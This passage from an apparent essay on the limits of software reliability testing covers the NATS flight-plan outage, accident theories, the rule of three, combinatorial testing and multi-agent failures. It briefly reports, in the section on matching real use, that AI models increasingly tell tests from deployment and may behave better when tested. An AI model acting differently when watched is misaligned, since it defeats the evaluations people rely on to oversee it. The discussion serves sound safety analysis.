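Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, while the software handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. A second interaction made the fault hard to repair. The system that forwards messages from Eurocontrol keeps each plan in a queue until the processing software confirms that it has handled the plan. The processing software had shut down before confirming this one, so each time engineers reconnected the two systems, the message system sent the plan again and the processing software shut down again. The CAA panel found that both systems were working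 as designed.

NATS engineers knew each system well, but engineers at the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, better understood how the two worked together. NATS did not contact the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure began. The NATS on-call engineer had first tried to fix the problem remotely and then needed an hour and a half to reach the site. The manufacturer estimated that it found a solution about half an hour after NATS contacted it. Staff moved the plan to a separate queue, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27, five hours and 55 minutes after it had stopped. NATS lifted the last flight restrictions at 18:03.

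The CAA estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel could not confirm these numbers because the airlines declined to share their passenger lists. It estimated that the total cost was probably £75 million to £100 million.

Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. The controllers' system held four hours of flight data, and NATS limited the number of flights before those data ran out. There was enough slack to protect aircraft in the air, but much less in airlines' schedules, because a cancelled flight left planes and crews in the wrong places and later flights were already full. Whether the system counts as tightly coupled therefore depends on whether one is trying to prevent accidents or disruption to schedules.

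Not every component worked as its designers intended. NATS's design guide described the logic for handling duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer missed it when writing the code. The 2018 version of the software also contained a separate check that would have sent the Paris plan to staff for manual processing. That check disappeared when the manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021, and NATS learned this only from tests in June 2024. The shutdown, the backup and the queue fit Leveson's model, in which components do what engineers specified and still cause harm together, but an ordinary programming omission triggered them.

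The software had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without this fault appearing. Some of those plans were processed by a version that would have handled the Paris plan, so their success is weak evidence about the version in use on the day of the failure.

This was conventional software that followed rules that programmers had written, so the case cannot show how often AI systems fail in this way. But it does bear on the premises of the argument against guarantees. It supports the premise that outcomes depend on interactions, since the harm depended on the airline's route, Eurocontrol's additions, the queue and the staff rota. It also supports the premise that tests cover only some interactions. NATS tested the software with large volumes of historic and simulated flight plans, and concluded in its own investigation that testing every combination was not feasible. The 2021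 rewrite shows how a system can change after release in ways its operator does not know about. But the case gives little support to the premise that nobody can list the relevant interactions, because NATS had described the duplicate waypoints in its own design guide.

### High reliability, measurement and hindsight

Some hazardous organisations run for long periods with few accidents, which seems to contradict Perrow. The political scientist Todd La Porte, the organisational researcher Karlene Roberts and others studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and colleagues later identified five habits that such organisations share. Staff think constantly about what could fail, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from errors,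 and defer to the people with the most relevant experience.

The British failure offers some support for deferring to experience. Because NATS staff followed the escalation procedure, more than three hours passed before anyone called the company engineer who knew the system best. NATS concluded that contacting the manufacturer earlier would most likely have shortened the disruption.

But these organisations probably do not refute Perrow. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to allow time to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers could delay or divert aircraft in peacetime, which is when the researchers observed them. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that the staff knew almost everything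 technical about their work, which would mean that the systems were not complex in Perrow's sense.

Even the safety record is hard to interpret. Roberts counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation passes this test if every second counts as an opportunity to fail. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period, and they note that landing on an aircraft carrier has a relatively high accident rate. Research on highly reliable organisations still usefully describes good practice, but it does not show that good practice is enough in a tightly coupled system that its staff do not fully understand.

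Perrow's terms are also hard to measure. He placed whole industries on his chart, although engineers can design two plants in the same industry very differently. Leveson and colleagues compare the chart with the historical record and find a poor match. Nuclear weapons are in the most dangerous part of the chart, but none had detonated by accident by the time they wrote. Commercial aircraft are there too, despite their very low accident rate. Mining is lower on the chart, although it has historically been very dangerous.

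This comparison is not decisive. Nuclear weapons have had many near misses, so the lack of a detonation could be due to good design or to luck. Industries also differ in the harm their accidents can cause, as Leveson and colleagues themselves emphasise. A bakery and an oil refinery both transform materials, but an accident in the refinery is likely to be much worse. A more basic problem is that Perrow's chart may be circular. He admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents, in which case the chart could not provide independent evidence that coupling causes accidents. He suggested testing the chart on systems he had not examined, with more rigorous definitions.

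Hindsight affects both theories. In 2018, a test with two waypoints called DVL would have covered one of a huge number of possible combinations. It is easy to write that test now because we know about Deauville and Devil's Lake. NATS identified six conditions that all had to be present, including that the duplicate waypoints lay on either side of UK airspace and that the real exit point was missing from the airline's plan. NATS and the manufacturer maintain that nobody could reasonably have found this combination before release.

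The CAA panel was more critical. Since NATS had specified how the software should handle duplicate waypoints, the panel expected the manufacturer to have tested that function and NATS to have checked it. People in aviation also knew about the general problem. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a name with another, and a duplicate beacon name had contributed to the Cali crash 28 years earlier.

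Testers could have inserted an artificial error into one plan and watched what happened to all the others, without having to think of duplicate names. This might have revealed that the backup would shut down too and that the queue would keep sending the plan. The panel concluded that the design should have set such a plan aside. NATS replied that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were faulty, so stopping was the safest choice. That is a reasonable argument for alerting an engineer, but not for sending the backup a plan that had just stopped the main system. The manufacturer agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented this.

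### From industrial accidents to AI

Writers on AI have used these theories mainly to identify features that could make accidents more likely. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises Matthijs Maas's 2018 argument that AI systems are prone to normal accidents. His reasons include their complexity and opacity, the speed of their interactions, and competition between developers. Suggested remedies include making AI easier to interpret, limiting its autonomy, and slowing interactions between systems. The reasons are plausible, since opacity makes an unfolding accident harder to understand and speed leaves less time to stop it. But they apply to AI in general, and a tax office cannot work out from them how likely its own system is to fail.

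Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) follows Leveson in asking engineers to find and then remove or control hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to a loss. It criticises approaches to AI that confuse safety with better functionality. The British case shows the difference, because software that calculated routes faster would still have shut down.

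*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* claims that more complex AI components with broader roles will lead to more normal accidents. Researchers could in principle test this, but they would need a way to measure complexity that does not depend on knowing which systems have already failed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests only that someone might one day formulate similar theories quantitatively for AI.

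*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular deployment requires describing the relevant interactions. In a benefits office, researchers could record how many other systems act on the AI's output and how long a caseworker has to stop a wrong decision before a family loses money. If they did this in many offices before knowing which would have serious failures, they could test whether tighter coupling predicts more such failures.

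## How much failure-free testing can prove

The NATS software had processed over 15 million flight plans before the Paris plan stopped it. A long record without failures limits how high the failure rate can be, and the limit is easy to calculate. But when failures must be extremely rare, confirming that by testing usually takes more trials than anyone can run.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, regardless of what happened on other trials. A trial can be a mile of driving, a flight plan or a benefit claim. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, testers can reject any value of p that would have made this record very unlikely, which by convention often means a probability of 5% or less:

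(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the inequality holds when p is at least about 3/n. Testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 correct decisions on benefit claims, with no errors, give an upper limit of 1% on the error rate.

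At a failure rate of 3/n, n trials would produce three failures on average, so the rule excludes rates at which testers should have seen about three or more failures. The probability that the system's failure rate is below 3/n also depends on what testers had reason to believe before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra trials. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free trials as 4.6/n at 99% confidence, so testers need about 50% more trials than at 95%. But showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. The strictest level in the safety standard that Ladkin discusses is less than one failure in 100 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need 300 million hours without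 a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

For NATS, 15 million successful plans give an upper limit on the failure rate of one in five million plans. The company handled roughly three million plans a year, so this record is consistent with a fault that stopped the software as often as every 20 months.

### Road deaths and aircraft software

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles, or 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

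Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers requires more driving. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars really do cause 20% fewer deaths, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take the same fleet 500 years. If the cars cause only 5% fewer deaths, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. The standard for comparison also changes over time, because human drivers' death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

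Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that driverless cars do no worse. The fleet could drive that far in two months. But this would not directly answer the question about deaths, because a car could be very good at avoiding minor collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed.

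Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard, commonly quoted for airliners as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this standard would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for ten billion hours on average before its first failure. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait:

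| Copies running at once | Average time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems. By the rule of three, testers would also need to run the software without failure for about three times as long as the table shows to have 95% confidence.

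### Repairing faults

Testing also lets developers find and repair faults, which should make the software more reliable, but each improvement tends to take longer than the last. Littlewood and Strigini used test data from a command and control system to estimate how long it would run, on average, before failing again. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the system's total running time grew nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimate grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units.

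This happens because the faults that cause the most frequent failures usually appear first. Developers repair them, and rarer faults remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault hardly matters, but a system with 5,000 of them would fail about once a year.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers had removed faults from several programs one at a time. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and less than 0.1% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

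A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to become highly confident in a repair seems to be to run the repaired software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. This is probably a bigger problem for machine learning, because retraining a model to correct one kind of mistake can change its answers to unrelated cases. Successes before the retraining are then weaker evidence about the new model.

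### What a failure-free period says about the next one

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how long a system is likely to keep working after a period without failures. If the testers have no useful prior knowledge about the system, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for at least t more hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Testers can be 95% sure that it won't fail only for about the next 53 hours. To have a 50% chance that it will run for a billion hours without failing, they would first need to test it for a billion hours and see no failures.

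These numbers depend on how one represents a lack of prior knowledge, and people who know something about the system can justify different numbers. But a short test adds little to what they already believe. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers can run a system for only 1,000 hours but want even odds that it will run for a million hours without failing. They would essentially have to believe in those odds before the test.

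### Systems that make few decisions

Flight software may process ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. A system that processes one input a day has far fewer opportunities to fail, so each input can carry a higher risk for the same overall reliability. Testers don't have to wait a day between inputs, either. Butler and Finelli calculated the average time until testers would find a failure if the system had to meet the same one-in-a-billion standard and they could test ten inputs a second:

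| Inputs in real use | Average test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

This helps some public offices but not aircraft, because engineers can do little to slow down a flight control system. Suppose an office decides one grant application per working day, or 250 a year, and would accept an average of one wrong decision in ten years. The error rate must then be below 1 in 2,500, and testers need 7,500 correct decisions to show this. A program that takes ten seconds per application would finish the test in 21 hours.

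The testers also have to know the right answers. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. If an official needs half an hour to work out the right decision, 7,500 applications would take about two years of full-time work. The office could instead compare the program with its own past decisions. But if 1% of those are wrong, even a perfect program would disagree with about 75 of the 7,500, and someone would have to investigate each disagreement. The office would also need 30 years to receive 7,500 applications, so most of the test cases would have to come from elsewhere.

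Software with simple inputs can be much easier to check. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test of a control algorithm at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran and checked 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer could test all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs to a program within a day, if the program takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values.

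Testers who have tried every input do not need the rule of three, provided the checking program is correct and each output depends only on the current input. Trying every input might be possible for a formula that calculates a benefit from a few numbers, but not for an AI model that reads applicants' letters, because there are far too many possible letters.

### Matching real use

The rule of three applies to future use only if the tests match the operational profile, the mix and frequency of situations in real use. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, so a taxi company in a foggy city would need to know which system it was buying.

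Suppose a car completes 3,000 test trips without a failure, all in clear weather. This puts an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate in clear weather. If 5% of real trips are in fog, the overall failure rate could still be as high as about 5.1%, because the car might fail on every foggy trip. If 150 of the 3,000 failure-free trips had been in fog, the 0.1% limit would apply to the overall rate. But the limit for fog alone would be 2%, which may be too high for someone who usually travels in fog.

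Small differences between testing and use can matter too. Ladkin describes critical software with a maintenance mode that gives engineers access to its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in earlier use but occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will sometimes fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise identical.

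In another of Ladkin's cases, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. The developers had tried to avoid this dependence, so they would have had no reason to include GPS interference in an operational profile.

Ladkin also requires testers to have detected every failure. This is difficult in public offices, where people may never appeal when the system wrongly rejects their claims. If staff notice only one wrong decision in ten, 3,000 decisions without a known error are consistent with a true error rate as high as 1%, rather than 0.1%.

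Even if test cases perfectly match real use on release day, they may not match it later, for example when a benefits office starts receiving claims from people who lost their jobs in a recession. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even a very long run of successes may not establish an upper limit on its failure rate in use.

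### Failures with a common cause

A common-cause failure occurs when one event makes many units fail together. Such failures are a serious problem for the rule of three, which assumes that trials are independent.

Suppose 1,000 benefits offices use the same AI model and each decides 100 claims a day. After 30 days, they have decided three million claims without an error. The rule gives an upper limit of one error per million claims, or one wrong decision every ten days across all the offices. But suppose that, about once a year, a faulty update to a shared database makes the model decide every claim wrongly for a day. This causes 100,000 wrong decisions a year, an average error rate of about 0.27%, more than 2,700 times the rule's limit. There is a 92% chance that no such update will happen during the 30 days of testing.

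For this kind of failure there were only 30 separate trials, one per day, so it is a mistake to count three million. Applying the rule to days gives an upper limit of one bad day in ten. To show with 95% confidence that bad days happen less than once a year, the agency would need about three years without one. Adding offices would not shorten this, because they would all fail on the same day. More copies speed up testing, as in Butler and Finelli's table, only when the copies can fail independently.

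A single outage can end a large network's good reliability record. Littlewood and Strigini mention US telephone switches that reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Engineers sometimes try to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two are wrong on the same run during an hour is about one in 100 million. If all three always fail together, that probability is 0.36%, more than 300,000 times as high.

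Testing cannot easily show which of these is closer to the truth. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent. A test lasting 100 years would have only about an 8% chance of revealing such a joint failure.

Experiments with less reliable programs suggest that independence is a poor assumption. In one that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. An AI and the official who checks its decisions could also fail together, because an unusual claim may confuse both.

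### Simulation

Since real trials take so long, developers also use simulation, which can present a driverless car with rare dangers as often as they like. The driverless taxi company Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had occurred between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

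This is good evidence that the software avoids some deadly mistakes that people make. But the researchers started with crashes that humans had caused, so the test could not reveal mistakes that only a computer would make. In general, a billion simulated miles without a death put an upper limit on the death rate in the simulator. How well that limit applies to real roads depends on whether the developers included the dangers that matter, and running the same simulator for longer cannot show whether they did. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation as well as real driving, but they expect some uncertainty about safety to remain when the cars go on sale.

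### The mileage of driverless fleets

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just under the report's figure of 275 million.

This does not show that Waymo's cars kill no more people than human drivers do. The 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. It counts them under "serious injury or worse" and says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths alone. The US average is also the wrong comparison for taxis in a few cities, since it includes motorcycles, lorries and motorways.

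The evidence on injuries is much stronger, as Kalra and Paddock's calculations suggest it should be. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with at least one serious injury or death were 95% less common. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but from crash reports that US regulators require.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, separately studied about 50 million of the driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in crashes of all kinds was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, so a single average could mislead a city about to allow the cars.

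Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. Waymo drives millions of miles a week. If we assume five million, a new version would need over a year to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then. Miles from older versions are still useful because successive versions presumably have much in common, but nobody knows exactly how much weight to give them.

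Most importantly, the cars could drive these miles only because Waymo had already put them into service. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the trade-off in releasing the cars early, which might make them improve faster and save more lives overall, but public anger about crashes could stop the industry. The records of large fleets help regulators decide whether driverless cars should stay on the road, but a regulator considering the first such fleet has no comparable record.

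### Knowledge of the design

Engineers judge a new bridge by more than the number of lorries that cross it safely. They understand how steel bends, and they can build the bridge to carry much more than its normal load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this kind of understanding and spare strength helps less with software, because one unusual combination of inputs can cause a failure even when very similar inputs do not.

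A developer's past success also provides some evidence. If all n systems built with a method have been reliable, and testers knew nothing about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next system will be reliable at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 92%. That may justify choosing the developer, but it is far below the confidence that a one-in-a-billion failure rate requires. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ.

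Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even all this evidence together cannot establish extremely low failure rates. But engineers can design the wider system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. They mention UK nuclear industry guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Under the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure would show this rate with 95% confidence, and running that many is often feasible. Ashmore suggests that if only a few million different inputs should trigger a safety shutdown, testers could try all of them.

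Engineers can then add a separate mechanical device. If it fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the software, both will fail together only once in ten million demands. Independence is easier to defend here than for two programs because the mechanical device contains no code. But a fire or a power loss could disable both, so the engineers also have to look for shared causes of failure.

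## Why components that pass their tests can fail together

A system with 20 components has 190 pairs of components that might interact and 1,140 groups of three. There are over a million groups of all sizes, so testers have to leave most of them untried. Their chances of finding the bad combinations depend on how many components a failure usually involves.

### How many factors a failure needs

In 1999 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began counting the factors behind software failures. A factor is an input or setting that must have a particular value for the failure to occur. For example, a failure that occurs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300 has two factors. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010) reports that a single factor was enough to cause 67% of the failures in a NASA database, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most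 three.

Kuhn, Simos and Kacker (2019) report similar results in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*. In 15 years of medical device recalls, 65% of software faults involved one factor and 96% involved at most two. Faults in a web browser and a web server tended to involve more, but no failure the researchers had seen needed more than six. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, this finding is based on thousands of failure reports.

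The pattern may come from the way people write programs. A program branches by checking whether a condition holds. Kuhn and colleagues counted the variables in 7,685 such conditions from aircraft software, and the distribution closely resembled the one for the number of variables needed to trigger a fault in untested software. Programmers presumably seldom write a condition with seven variables, so few failures depend on that many.

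These records contain only failures that somebody noticed, reported and explained, and NIST describes the results as "not conclusive". The largest number of conditions in the records is six, for the NATS shutdown, by the company's count. If eight independent conditions each hold a tenth of the time, they coincide once in 100 million runs, and a failure that rare could easily be missing from the data.

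### Covering every pair or triple

If failures need at most three factors, testers don't have to try every combination of all the settings. They need a set of tests that includes every combination of any three settings at least once. Engineers call this combinatorial testing, and it saves work because each test covers many small combinations at the same time. With three on/off settings, for example, four tests cover every pair:

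| Test | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of off and on. If the program fails whenever A and B are both on, test 4 will reveal it. If it fails only when all three are on, these tests will miss it, and testers would need all eight combinations to be sure.

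The reduction in tests is larger with more settings. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations. They form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight combinations, which makes 960 to cover. Each test covers 120 of these, one per group, so eight tests would be enough if they never overlapped. Some overlap is unavoidable, and NIST's set has 13 tests. Kuhn and colleagues also consider a device with 34 on/off switches, which has about 17 billion possible inputs (2³⁴). For that device, 33 tests cover every combination of any three switches, and 85 cover every combination of any four.

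For n settings with v possible values each, the number of tests that cover every group of t settings is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n. Adding settings therefore requires few extra tests, because n appears only inside the logarithm, but adding values or covering larger groups requires many more. NIST calculated the numbers of tests for a smartphone app that must work with nine settings, such as screen size and keyboard type, which each have three to five values. The table uses NIST's assumption that testing one configuration takes 15 minutes.

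| What the tests cover | Configurations | Hours of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of settings | 29 | 7 |
| Every group of three | 137 | 34 |
| Every group of four | 625 | 156 |
| Every group of five | 2,532 | 633 |
| Every group of six | 9,168 | 2,292 |
| All combinations | 172,800 | 43,200 |

NIST compared the method with exhaustive testing on a web standard that covers events such as mouse clicks. It had written over 36,000 tests, which included every combination of the chosen values. A set of 702 tests that covered every pair of values produced 27 failures, and a set of 1,342 that covered every group of three produced the same number. A set of 1,818 that covered every group of four produced all 72 failures found by the exhaustive tests. Testers who stopped when groups of three revealed nothing new would have missed 45 of the 72.

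In another trial, graduate students at the University of Texas at Dallas used the method on a subway control system. They found 22 bugs in two weeks, including six of the seven that the company's original tests had found in two months.

Random tests can do nearly as well as combinatorial tests when bad combinations are common. Kuhn and colleagues describe a network simulator with about 31 million configurations, some of which cause a deadlock, where the network stops passing data. A set of 752 combinatorial tests found 14 deadlocks, and the same number of random tests found between 10 and 13 on average. Kuhn and colleagues divide the 14 by 31 million and rate the risk of an accidental deadlock as low. The risk appears much higher, because about 1.5% of the random configurations deadlocked. If that sample was representative, nearly half a million of the 31 million configurations would deadlock.

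Planned tests have a clearer advantage when testers want to be certain of covering every combination. For ten settings with four values each, 151 planned tests cover every combination of values for any three settings, while random selection needs over 900.

Experienced engineers also leave gaps when they choose tests by judgement. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues examined over 7,000 tests that engineers had carefully prepared for a spacecraft system with 82 variables. The tests included every combination of values for only 82% of the pairs of variables. They left out at least one combination for each of the remaining pairs, roughly 600 in all. Engineers who have a list of such gaps can fill them with a few more tests.

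So for conventional software, the million subsets are less of an obstacle than they seem. If each of 20 components could only be on or off, 33 tests at most would cover all 1,140 groups of three. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing groups of four to six as "effectively exhaustive", but does not claim that such tests will find every defect.

### Where combinatorial testing stops

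An income or a temperature can take a huge number of values, so testers have to choose a few. If a benefit stops at an income of 16,000, tests at 10,000 and 20,000 may miss a fault that affects only people at exactly 16,000. Testers who know the rule can pick values just below, at and just above the threshold, but a learned model has no written thresholds to look up.

Testers can describe free text by its properties, even though it has no settings. For a find-and-replace function, Kuhn and colleagues list seven properties, such as the length of the search text and whether it contains quotation marks. The values of these properties can be combined in 2,592 ways, and 19 tests cover every pair of values. The method works here because programmers know what tends to cause trouble in such a function.

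Nobody has an agreed list of the input properties to test for a language model that reads letters from benefit claimants. Its answer might depend on a letter's length, on whether the claimant mentions her rent before her children, or on a sentence that resembles an instruction to the model. Even tests that cover every group of six listed properties cannot rule out failures that depend on a property the testers left off the list.

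The order of events can matter too, and combinatorial methods can partly deal with this. Technicians can connect six devices in 720 orders, but Kuhn and colleagues give ten orders that together contain every possible sequence of any three. They warn, however, that timing can cause faults that these methods don't catch.

As with the grant applications, testers also have to know the correct result of every test. NIST considers this the most glaring problem. It is easy if they are looking for crashes. Programmers can also build checks into the software, such as a rule that a payment is never negative. In tests of smart cards, built-in checks let testers find 80% to 90% of errors. But a model that wrongly rejects a claim does not crash, and its decision may satisfy every built-in rule.

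It is also doubtful that the limit of six factors applies to learned models. Suppose a fraud model adds 0.6 points for each of 20 mildly suspicious features and flags any tax return with more than 10 points. It will flag an honest taxpayer who has 17 of the features, but three are never enough to trigger a flag. Tests that cover every group of three features may not include any return with 17 of them. Neural networks combine their inputs in more complicated ways, and usually all at once. NIST's evidence comes mainly from devices, browsers, servers and databases that run conventional software, so we cannot infer from it how many factors are typically needed to make a neural network fail.

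### How learned components weaken modularity

Engineers keep large programs manageable by dividing them into modules with clear tasks. They expect to replace a module without examining everything else, as long as the new one does its task at least as well. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning undermines this expectation. They wrote that "changing anything changes everything", because a model mixes its inputs together.

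Suppose a model at the hydrogen station estimates the concentration of leaked gas from two sensors, A and B. Sensor A is accurate, but B always reads 0.4 percentage points too high. In training, the model learns to average the two readings and subtract 0.2, which gives the right answer. Technicians then replace B with an accurate sensor. The new sensor passes its test, and the model passed its own before the change. But the model still subtracts 0.2, so when the true concentration is 4.1%, just above hydrogen's lower flammability limit of about 4%, its estimate is 3.9%.

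Retraining would remove this error, but it can also change how the model uses sensor A. If the two sensors have random errors of the same size, the best estimate gives each reading a weight of one half. If the new B has errors half as large, the best weights are one fifth for A and four fifths for B, even though A has not changed. If B later breaks and reads zero, the estimate will fall by 80% instead of 50%. Engineers can work this out on paper for two sensors, but with hundreds of inputs they generally have to retest the whole system after each change.

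Models that score equally well on a test can also have learned different things. D'Amour and colleagues showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same type of model several times on the same data, varying only random details such as the starting weights. The resulting models scored about equally well on ordinary test data, but some performed better than others under changed conditions, such as blurred photographs.

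Suppose that in a tax office's old records, every firm that hid income took cash and filed late, while the honest firms did neither. A model can separate the two groups perfectly using cash, lateness or both. The test cases come from the same records, so the score is the same whichever the model uses. Then the office starts sending reminders, and everyone files on time. A model that relies on lateness will now catch none of the firms that hide income, while one that relies on cash will work as before. If the office retrains its model every year, the model could switch from one to the other without any change in its test score.

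Both papers appeared when organisations mostly trained their own models for single tasks. Many now build on general-purpose language models from a few companies, and these models can be similar enough to make the same mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of over 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If every question had four options and the three wrong ones were equally likely to be chosen, two models that erred independently would give the same wrong answer only a third of the time.

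An office that uses one language model to check another should therefore expect the checker to miss more mistakes than its test score suggests. The checker may still be better than none, because two models with the same score sometimes disagree. But the office cannot tell from their scores whether they will disagree in the cases that matter.

### Failures in groups of AI agents

Reid and colleagues use "AI agent" to mean a language model with software that lets it plan a step, carry it out with a tool, look at the result and repeat. In a multi-agent system, several agents can affect what the others know or do. They often communicate in ordinary language, which makes their interactions hard to list in advance.

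Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and two nights in a hotel. The chatbot passes an accurate summary to a booking agent, but the summary doesn't include where the contractor lives or what class of seat he should have. Most people who travel for the company are executives from head office, so the booking agent assumes he is one too and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. Both agents could still pass their own tests if the chatbot were tested on the accuracy of its summaries and the booking agent on whether it books what it understands.

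A simple remedy in this case is to have the chatbot fill in a form with fields for the departure airport and the class of seat. If a field is empty, the booking agent stops and asks for the missing information. Reid and colleagues consider such forms among the most effective protections.

Coordination problems like this are common in experimental systems. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues classified the failures in records of several multi-agent systems. About a third were coordination failures. For example, an agent withheld information that another needed, did not ask for clarification, or took an action that did not match its own reasoning. The rest had other causes, such as poor instructions from the designers or inadequate checks on the final result. Better design might therefore have prevented most of these failures without a new theory of interaction.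 The study used language models that are now out of date, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

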